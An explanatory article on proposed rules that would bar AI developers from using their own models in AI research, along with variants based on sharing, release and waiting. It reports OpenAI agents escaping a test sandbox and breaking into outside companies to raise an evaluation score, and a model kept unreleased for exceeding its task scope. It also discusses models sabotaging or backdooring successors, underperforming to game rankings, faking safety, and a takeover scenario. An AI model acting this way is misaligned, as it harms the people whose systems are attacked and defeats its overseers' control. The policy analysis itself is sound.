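# Rules that would bar AI developers from using their own models to speed up their own research

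## How AI companies use their own models to build the next ones

The companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to help build their successors. This is called dogfooding, an old software industry term for a company's use of its own product in its own work, from the phrase "eating your own dog food". In AI it has come to mean a developer's use of its own models in its own AI research. In 2026 several people proposed anti-dogfooding rules, under which a developer could speed up its research only with models that someone else had made. Other proposals would allow dogfooding if the developer first shared the model, released it or waited. Whether any of these rules makes sense depends a good deal on what the models do inside the companies and how much sooner the companies have them than everyone else does.

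*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an ordinary case of dogfooding at OpenAI, where a team spent five months building an internal software product and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write every line. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and reacting to the results.) The team guessed that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The dispute over dogfooding is about companies using their models to build the next ones.

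A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making models more capable, and an accelerator is a model that speeds up this work. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it.

### The steps of AI research

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a cheaper way to train it, and people still do most of the choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorted the output of its research staff's coding agents by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to measure judgment directly in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026). Its staff took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed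 Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

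Before a company can use a research idea, someone must write the programs that carry it out and the infrastructure that runs them on thousands of chips. Engineers at Anthropic can give Claude a loosely stated goal and let it choose the method. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A new model also needs training data, mostly text, code and images. Engineers gather and filter this data with programs that models now help write, and models also produce some of the training examples.

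Researchers test an idea on a small scale before trying it on a large one. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. As Anthropic points out, the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not measure how much faster real training would be.

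In another experiment, the company gave the agents more freedom to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

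Ideas that survive go into the main training run, in which the new model learns from the bulk of its data. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and told reporters that this was its first model for which other models had played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Much of the help that models give in training is troubleshooting. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

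Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. One model can serve as another's opponent at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose hostile instructions Astra learned to resist. In the final step, testing, OpenAI again used attacking models, this time to write prompts that checked this resistance. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so that Astra could not pass merely because it had trained on that attacker's methods.

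### Assistance, loop and full self-improvement

Models have some part in every step. People often call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term to mean quite different things. For Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, RSI is "when AI systems help train their successors", and by that standard it is already here. Scientific American described it as the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with "little human input". Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet.

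Suppose a model halves the time its developer needs to build the next one. If later models are no better as research tools, each will also take half the time it would have taken without such help, so progress is faster but does not keep accelerating.

A feedback loop requires faster research to produce a model that speeds up research even more, further shortening the work on the next model. These gains must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. People may still set the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading into a stage where gains compound while humans remain in charge of direction.

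The part of the work that does not speed up limits how much a company's models can accelerate its research, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If 90% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes only about 5.3 times faster, and it could not go more than ten times faster however fast the model did that 90%. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing more code.

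Full RSI would take people out of the research. Each version of Claude would build the next "without human involvement", as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put it in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The speed of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems found ways to use it better. A month earlier, Clark had told reporters that the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That is one insider's forecast, and Anthropic's June publication is more guarded, calling full RSI possible but not inevitable.

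### How far the practice has gone

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on internal use of their own models. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution method has gaps and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated.

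Anthropic's best-known figure is less reliable. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. These figures also measure output per person rather than how fast models improve. In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

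By OpenAI's count, as of mid-August 2026 AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Before June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

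This does not mean that research goes three times faster. An hour of an agent's running time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, and OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such metrics. Its computing power had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once to steer the agents in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

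The companies produced these figures themselves, and both have reasons to look advanced. But they also supplied the caveats, and every measure they report points in the same direction.

### Why the developer has the best model first

A developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is useful, but the public has to wait for tests, safeguards and a staged release. The resulting difference in capability between the best model inside a company and the best one available to the public is the internal-public gap.

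Astra shows how the gap arises. OpenAI was already running training experiments on Astra-class models on 20 July 2026. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company tightened its security and let its own staff use Astra as a coding agent only after new alignment tests and a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the critical rating, which called for stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow over the coming days.

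Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Sottiaux said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months. Those plans were for things to ship at a developer conference, so the remark is better evidence about products than about research. Research spending is consistent with Sottiaux's account, though. The median researcher's daily use of agents rose steeply from late July, going from around $150 to around $600. Willison guessed that this was when staff gained access to Astra, but OpenAI has not given the reason for the increase.

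The release of GPT-6 Astra closed the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models only briefly, if at all. On 8 September OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a next-generation model it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Some models may never be released. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next Astra model, on the ground that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

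### The private lead and the call for pacing

The worry behind the anti-dogfooding rule is that rivals will always be working with tools at least a generation behind if a developer uses an unreleased model to help build a better one, then keeps that one private while it helps build a third. Liberty, a newsletter writer, asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", and suspects that the gap may reappear with each generation. He also notes that AI techniques spread much faster than, for instance, chip manufacturing know-how, which works against such a lead.

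Anthropic has described something close to this loop as a selling point. In a video for investors in November 2026, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown spoke of "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a developer train the same model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that once took 100 units of computing takes 25. Brown said that the multipliers stack, that they are hard for others to replicate, and that Claude will in time be able to find them by itself. The video is weak evidence that the loop works, since a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to talk up its lead, but it is somewhat better evidence that a leading developer hopes to profit from one.

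Outsiders might also fail to notice the loop, because it would run on unreleased models, and the public learns about those largely through what developers choose to publish. One open question Anthropic lists for its research institute is who should be told if RSI begins. OpenAI wants the law to require developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Both reflect an older fear, which Fortune (2026) summarised in its report on OpenAI's figures, that RSI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly outrun people's ability to control them. Some researchers instead hope that automated research will find new ways to make AI follow human intentions.

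By the summer of 2026, some industry leaders wanted a way to slow AI development. In its June publication, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

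A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In this debate, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved by akrolsmir (2026). The count had grown to 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and Willison gave it as 1,324 on 2 August.

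Who signed the open letter mattered more than how many people did, because leaders of the companies that had faced most of the demands for pacing were now making that demand themselves. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Amodei later proposed a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

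The letter asks for the ability to slow down if necessary, but does not call for a pause. It says no company has slowed down already because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. A rule about whose models a developer may use in its own research could be one such tool. The Decoder noted that the signatories do not agree with one another.

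## The case for barring a developer from using its own model

In a Twitter thread on 10 June 2026, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, proposed what he called an "easy solution" for slowing recursive self-improvement (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The developer with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. He made the proposal seven weeks before the open letter asked for tools to slow AI development.

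Howard argued that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that it would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance". His thread criticized Anthropic, which had just released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how much it would help outsiders develop frontier language models, while Anthropic's own researchers could still use the company's top model. Howard considered this the opposite of the safe path, because the frontier would advance and the imbalance would grow.

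In the same thread, Howard said he opposed trying to slow RSI and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", so any case for the rule has to stand without his support. He suggested it to test the sincerity of companies that ask for a slowdown. He argued that if such a company has the best model, it should make sure its own organisation can't use it. Anthropic was the obvious company to test, since it had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause a few days earlier. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. A company that unilaterally stopped using its own model would probably avoid that problem, since it would not be making an agreement with a competitor.

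The argument for Howard's rule also can't claim that the frontier would stand still by definition. The frontier is set by the best model, whoever made it, and the rule stops only one company from using that model. The frontier would stand still only if nobody else could advance it and that company could not advance it by other means. But the rule also gives everyone else the best research tool available. If the second-placed developer uses the leader's model to build a better one, the frontier has advanced and nobody has broken the rule. The ban then passes to the new leader, the old leader may use the model that overtook its own, and the same thing can happen again. The first leader can also keep working in the meantime, because its staff can use the next-best model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes this point about a different rule,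 under which research would carry on with a model only slightly behind the newest. By definition, Howard's rule ensures only that no model helps its own maker's frontier research while it is ranked first.

Howard's first claim fails because rivals would overtake the leader, but that is good evidence for the second claim. If rivals have the leader's best model and the leader can't use it, the leader will find it hard to pull away. Anthropic's limits on Fable had the opposite effect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) likens them to "pulling up of the ladder", since they made it harder for other companies, academics and open-source developers to catch up. Howard's two aims conflict to some extent, though, because helping the stragglers may speed up the whole field.

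Howard did not use the name "anti-dogfooding", which has no known first use in print. The rule is narrower than its name suggests. It would not stop OpenAI's staff from using Codex to write an ordinary software product, or Anthropic's lawyers from asking Claude about a contract, because neither speeds up AI research.

### The terms of the rule

Howard's proposal is the leader-only version. The cross-use version would bind every developer, allowing each to speed up its AI research only with other developers' models. Nobody seems to have published a full statement of this version, so the terms here are the ones it would need in order to work.

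| | Leader-only version | Cross-use version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The developer of the top-ranked model | Every developer |
| Which models it covers | The top-ranked model | All of a developer's own models, old or new, released or not |
| What it forbids | Using that model for work on frontier AI | Using those models to speed up AI R&D |
| What a bound developer may use | Its own lesser models and anyone else's models | Other developers' models |
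| Who must supply whom | The leader must give everyone else access | Nobody has to supply anybody |

The leader-only version of the rule would need a ranking of models, and companies would have good reason to manipulate it. One model may be best at coding and another at science, so the ranking would presumably have to measure skill at AI research. It would also have to include unreleased models, because otherwise a company could escape the ban by keeping its best model to itself, which the rule's supporters want to discourage.

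In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, discusses how outsiders could measure internal models. Auditors would see the companies' test results, and some tests would be private so that companies could not prepare for them. The group warns that a company might still train its models to underperform, but it thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. The group was writing about other rules, but a company that would lose the use of its best model if it ranked first would have at least as much reason to make its models underperform. The cross-use version has no ranking to manipulate, although a law would still have to define which companies count as developers.

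If every model were for sale, the two versions would differ less than the table suggests. Under both, the leader could not use the best model and everyone else could. The cross-use version would also bar the leader from using its own previous model, so it would have to use the best one made by a rival. The difference matters much more if developers refuse to sell. Howard's rule obliges the leader to give access. Under a cross-use rule without that obligation, a developer whose rivals all refused would have to work by hand or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

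The cross-use version of the rule has to define when a model counts as a developer's own, and open-weight models make that harder. A company could download a rival's model, train it further on its own research code and end up with a model much better suited to its work. If the law still treated the result as the rival's model, the company could use a model it had customized to speed up its own research, which the rule is meant to prevent. A workable rule would probably have to treat any model that a developer has substantially retrained as that developer's own.

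The forbidden activities are harder to define. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to make mathematical operations run more efficiently on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end is full RSI. Howard's phrase "working on frontier AI", read literally, covers the whole spectrum, including the mundane work.

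A drafter could choose narrower wording. Anthropic's limits on outsiders named tasks such as building the systems for a model's main training run and designing AI chips. The AI Futures Project, in discussing a cap on the models that may do AI research, uses broader wording that covers any research an AI conducts or assists. The project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The broad wording is probably better suited to a rule against developers using their own models for research, because one model can improve the next by filtering data and speeding up chips, among other ways. But it also forbids a great deal of work that nobody finds alarming, and it leaves hard cases unresolved, such as a model that grades its successor's answers.

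### The argument for the rule

A developer that builds a better research tool can currently use it to develop its own next model. The cross-use version would prevent this. A better Claude could speed up research at OpenAI or Google but not at Anthropic, which would benefit only if one of those companies then built a better model and let Anthropic use it. Better models could still speed up the development of even better ones across the industry, but each step would have to happen at a different company from the last, and no company could go through several generations of self-improvement alone.

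The rule would also weaken the incentive to build such tools. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay in favour of a milder rule, illustrates the incentive with an imaginary contest. Google DeepMind's Gemini earns an A at scientific research but only a B- at coding. Anthropic's Claude earns an A- at coding, and Anthropic uses it to build another Claude that earns an A+ at science. Better coding has given Anthropic the lead in a field that has little to do with coding, and a developer that chooses not to automate its research will lose to one that automates it.

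The essay's remedy is to make developers share with their rivals any model they use internally. Its author expects that developers would then invest less in coding ability, since they could use their rivals' models, and more in things they don't have to share, such as data. The cross-use version would block Anthropic's route more directly, because Anthropic could not use the coding model for the second step. Companies would still have an incentive to improve coding models, and would keep doing so for their customers, because these models earn a lot of money, as the essay's author acknowledges.

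One worry about self-improvement is that a model could tamper with its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, imagines rogue agents inside a company's data centre poisoning the training data for future models and leaving backdoors in the test environments so that the next generation can escape. The AI Futures Project worries that models will become able to sabotage AI research and make the next model loyal to themselves. Under the cross-use version, Claude would not write the code or produce the training data for the next Claude.

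This protection is only partial, because another company's model would do the work and might have bad goals of its own. Anthropic would also know less about that model than about Claude, because it would not have trained the model or studied its internals. The rule would still prevent a single line of models in which each generation builds the next and can hide the same flaw in it.

A regulator could apply the rule without deciding whether any model is dangerous. It would need to establish who made a model and what its users are doing with it. An ordinary safety law has to specify which capabilities are dangerous, keep the list current as the technology changes, and catch companies that break the rules. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* uses this comparison to argue for sharing, and it works equally well for a ban on developers using their own models.

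The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal shows how much judgment the alternative can require. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's illustration, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to about 40%. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly 1% per company per month. Nobody can yet measure such a probability that precisely. In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but admitted that it is subjective and that companies would press the assessors for favourable results. By December Lifland, who writes for the group, thought that contested judgments about which models to block were very hard to avoid, given the present state of risk assessment.

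Under an anti-dogfooding rule, someone still has to judge whether a model is doing AI research. The AI Futures Project considers this feasible "with some iteration". A mistake in that judgment is easier to find and correct than a mistake about the probability of catastrophe.

The cross-use version would also apply to every developer equally. The AI Futures Project counts equal treatment as a merit of limits on computing power, because a government cannot easily use such limits to punish a company it dislikes. The leader-only version lacks this merit because it restricts one company at a time, and whoever controls the ranking decides which company that is.

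Most of a developer's business could continue as before. It could sell its best model to banks, hospitals and programmers, and its own staff could use the model for anything except AI research. It could also keep training new models with as much computing power as it could buy. By comparison, another of the AI Futures Project's options might reserve 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Under the leader-only version, however, the leader could no longer refuse to sell to a customer because it was a rival.

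The rule could still slow the developer's own research a lot, given the roughly fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported. Anthropic might keep much of that gain if a rival sold it a model that was nearly as good, but then the rule would do little to slow Anthropic.

People who doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research have less reason to object to the rule, because they think the developer would give up little. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for limiting AI research to older models, which would slow progress most where it would otherwise be fastest. The argument carries over to a rule that lets developers use each other's models but not their own, as long as the best models differ in capability. If several companies have equally good models, each can use another's instead of its own, and progress may be nearly as fast as before.

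The rule would also make any speed-up depend on models that someone other than the maker can examine. The OpenAI model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face was for internal research only. If safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind had been able to use it, they might have found problems that OpenAI missed, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*. Under the cross-use version, OpenAI could have kept such a model to itself but not used it to speed up its own AI research. For the model to speed up anyone's AI research, another developer would have needed access, and that developer's staff would have had a chance to see how the model behaved.

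But the rule would need a further condition, such as public release or access for independent testers, to ensure that outsiders saw a model before it sped up anyone's research. Without one, two companies could privately exchange unreleased models for use in their research, and everyone else would know no more about those models than they do now. Each company might notice faults in the other's model, but it may be reluctant to publicise them if it relies on that model and could lose access.

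Even without that condition, the rule would remove one reason for keeping the best model secret. Patel expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to the models they use internally. A release takes a lot of work, including misuse filters, interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review, and extra training in skills that don't help with AI research, such as making slides. This work slows the company's self-improvement. A run of powerful releases might also turn the public or the government against the company, especially once models begin to replace office workers. The company may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat better models now.

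Under a ban on own use, a developer could no longer use an unreleased model to speed up its research and reach superintelligence first. It could use the model for other internal work, but selling it would usually bring in more money. The company would still fear a public backlash, and it would have a new reason to keep the model from rival developers, since the model would speed up their research but not its own. It might therefore release the model with a block on AI research, much as Anthropic did with Fable. The public would then have the model and outsiders could test it, but no developer could use it to speed up AI research.

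## The case for letting developers use their own models only after sharing, releasing or waiting

A full bar would permanently keep a developer's own models out of its AI research. Other proposals would let the developer use a model after sharing it with rivals, releasing it to the public or waiting for a set time. Under any of these proposals, a company could still go through several generations of self-improvement by itself. Supporters hope that by the time the developer used each model, rivals would have the same tools or people would have had time to find its flaws.

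### Sharing with rivals

Under internal model transparency, a developer could use a new model in its research from the first day, but it would have to give researchers at rival developers access to the model. The essay that proposed the rule gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic uses a better coding model to overtake Google DeepMind at science. Under the rule, DeepMind's researchers would have the coding model too, so Anthropic would lose that advantage.

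DeepMind might even pull further ahead. Suppose it has spent its money on something it need not share, such as better data on scientific tasks. It can combine that data with Claude's coding ability to build a science model that Anthropic can't match without the data. Anthropic's spending on coding then helps DeepMind too, without Anthropic getting any use of the data in return.

The essay concludes that a lead in AI research tools would stop being a competitive advantage, so each developer would rather let somebody else pay for better coding models. The rule is meant to encourage this free-riding, which economists usually treat as a problem, because it would slow progress without anyone ordering a slowdown.

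The rule would probably shrink the developer's advantage a good deal without removing it. The company that trained a model knows its weaknesses, can train it further on its own code, and decides what the next model should be good at. A rival may also have fewer chips to run experiments on, however good the model it can use. DeepMind's researchers would be sending their work to Anthropic's servers, so the example holds only if Anthropic learns nothing useful about DeepMind's data from serving them.

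The best objection, which the author concedes, is that the rule probably speeds up AI progress as a whole in the short run. Suppose research goes four times as fast with Claude as it does by hand, and twice as fast with Gemini. Once both companies can use Claude, Anthropic works at the same speed as before and DeepMind works twice as fast as before. The rule would also keep more companies near the frontier, which would make a slowdown harder to arrange.

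The speed-up would come as soon as the rule took effect, but the slowdown would depend on companies changing what they invest in. They might not change much, since ordinary customers would still pay for coding models. If AI takes over most AI research within a couple of years, the slowdown may not have time to offset the speed-up.

Somebody would also have to decide which companies must share their models and which may receive access. A developer could give its rivals a weakened version, or charge so much that they hardly used it. The author thinks these problems can be solved but doesn't say how.

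The proposal would apply first to American companies, which are mainly racing each other, even though Chinese developers could meanwhile automate their research without any such limit. A later agreement might include China, which would have reason to join because sharing helps whoever is behind. But the United States would have reason to refuse, because it would be giving its best research tools to its main competitor.

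Internal model transparency is a reduced form of total research transparency, which the AI Futures Project made central to its plan for an agreement between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the full version as radical. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model, and could run the same experiments. Governments could then notice alarming research and agree to ban it. Internal model transparency is much easier to carry out because it covers only the finished model, but rivals would learn about a dangerous line of research only after it had produced something.

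### Releasing first

Internal model transparency would not better inform the public unless a developer also chose to release the model. In *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November 2026), Brinton proposed that developers use only publicly released models in their internal research. Brinton argues that the delay between internal use and release hides what the companies can do and intensifies the race between them. The rule would be clear, do little harm to the companies' revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China. Brinton does not think the rule alone would slow AI progress enough.

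A developer could meet Brinton's condition by releasing a model and using it to work on the next one the same day. On 2 December, Patel proposed a stricter version that would require a model to have been public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. A developer would not have to release every model, and could take the time it needed to build safeguards against misuse. It could also make the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries could not use it to speed up their own work during the 90 days. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used its Mythos model for AI research unless the public also had Claude Fable.

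The argument for this order is that a model can do harm from inside a research programme. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, describes an AI takeover in steps. A company first uses a model internally to build a more capable one. It then releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to. Although the takeover follows release, a safety test at that point may come too late, because the first model has already shaped the successor's goals and a successor that capable may pass by pretending to be safe.

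The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project. In late 2027, a model that has fully automated AI research builds a misaligned successor, one with goals its developers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to that successor. Humanity does not die until 2030, by which time it is much too late to intervene.

Yet much regulation applies when a model reaches the public. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. The post's author worries that such duties delay release without delaying internal use, widening the gap between the two. Well before the present debate, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluator METR, warned that internal use could itself pose unacceptable risks and called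 for evaluations earlier in a model's development.

Developers do not always protect themselves from their own models as carefully as they protect the public. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who had written a paper with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Their testimony counts against the assumption that a model is safer because it has stayed inside the company, though it comes from only two people and does not show how often a missing safeguard has mattered.

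Patel also expects companies to depend less and less on outside customers. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him citing a leaked investment letter, which estimates that Anthropic's own share of all Claude usage has reached about a third, compared with under a tenth during the year's first half. By the same letter's estimate, training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up over 70% of its computing power. If those estimates are right, a company could one day see little reason to keep serving the public. Requiring release first would give it a reason, because its own researchers could not use a model it had not released.

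But this incentive could lead a company to release a dangerous model, such as one that can help someone build a biological weapon, in the hope that its safeguards will hold. Patel replies that a company that doubts its safeguards should be even less willing to use the model to build a more powerful one. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. In his view, trusting a model to build its successor requires solving all the problems of a safe release, and others too. If a monitor misses a user getting help with a bioweapon, the company can't rely on it to catch agents tampering with the next model's training data.

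This is only partly right, because misuse and misalignment are different dangers. An obedient model would be dangerous to release, since it would obey a terrorist, but its developer could use it for research without fearing that it would sabotage the work. A model with hidden goals might refuse every dangerous request from the public and still corrupt its successor. Patel's reply is therefore stronger against a company that says it can't control or monitor its model than against one that trusts the model but not everyone who might use it. The rule would slow the second company's research until it could block misuse, which people who want slower progress may welcome.

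*Beware delaying public deployment* takes the misuse objection more seriously than Patel does. It says that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer for a while. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because release also shows people what the models can do and lets more of them prepare defences. A long delay could lead to a sudden jump in what the public, including attackers, can use. The balance may also differ by threat. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, but models can refuse dangerous requests in biology with less harm to defensive work.

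A company might instead give a model only to selected researchers, officials and businesses. That would put fewer dangerous tools in circulation, but the author guesses it would lose most of the benefits of a public release, including wider public awareness of what AI can do.

Even if release did no harm, 90 days without incident might not show much about whether a model is safe to use for RSI. Patel thinks this would be strong evidence, whereas AdamYedidia, who likes the proposal overall, is less convinced. The doubt is reasonable, because a model can behave well when answering customers and badly when it has access to its successor's training data. Patel's exception makes the problem worse, because if the public version refuses frontier AI research, its users will never see how it behaves when doing the work the rule covers.

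The rule would also mean that longer safety testing slows the developer's research. At present, a company can spend an extra month testing a model before release while its researchers work with it. If release had to come first, the researchers would have to wait another month to use the model, and the people running the tests would be under pressure to finish sooner. A law of this kind would probably also need a minimum standard for release, which would bring back some of the judgments about dangerous capabilities that a simple rule avoids.

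Rivals would benefit from release in any case. They could use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the faster progress that results as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models, though probably not big enough to outweigh the benefits. Blocking AI research requests in the public version would reduce this downside but may not stop distillation, since a rival can train on the model's answers to ordinary programming questions.

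### Waiting

A waiting rule would not require a developer to share or release its model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a rule under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI R&D. Most models would probably reach the public before they reached the developer's own researchers, who now get them first. But a company could also keep a model secret for nine months and then use it.

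The group also considered a ceiling on the capability of models used for research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call the age limit a lag and the ceiling a freeze. The best permitted model improves over time under a lag, but under a freeze it stays the same until somebody raises the ceiling. They think a cap on the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable is about as good as either, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap would slow research at once and the lag or freeze would do more later. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had argued that blocking internal deployment was a better way to pace AI than reallocating computing power.

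On 30 November, in a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Lifland reproduces in full, Amodei (2026) proposed a much shorter delay as part of an outline for federal legislation. Developers would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei presented this as a way to draw a line short of full RSI, which he considers dangerous.

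Anthropic will also try a version of this without waiting for a law. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step.

#### When the clock starts

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic, in its trial, both count from the end of a model's training. Amodei's legislative passage gives no starting point, but he seems to intend the same one. Patel would start counting only at public release.

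Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. Anthropic's trial rule would let the company use the model in capabilities research from 15 January. A 90-day wait counted from the end of training would allow this from 1 April, and the nine-month limit would allow it from 1 October. Brinton's rule would allow it from 1 March and Patel's from 30 May. If the developer never released the model, the waiting rules would still allow its use on the same dates, but Brinton's and Patel's rules would bar it from research permanently.

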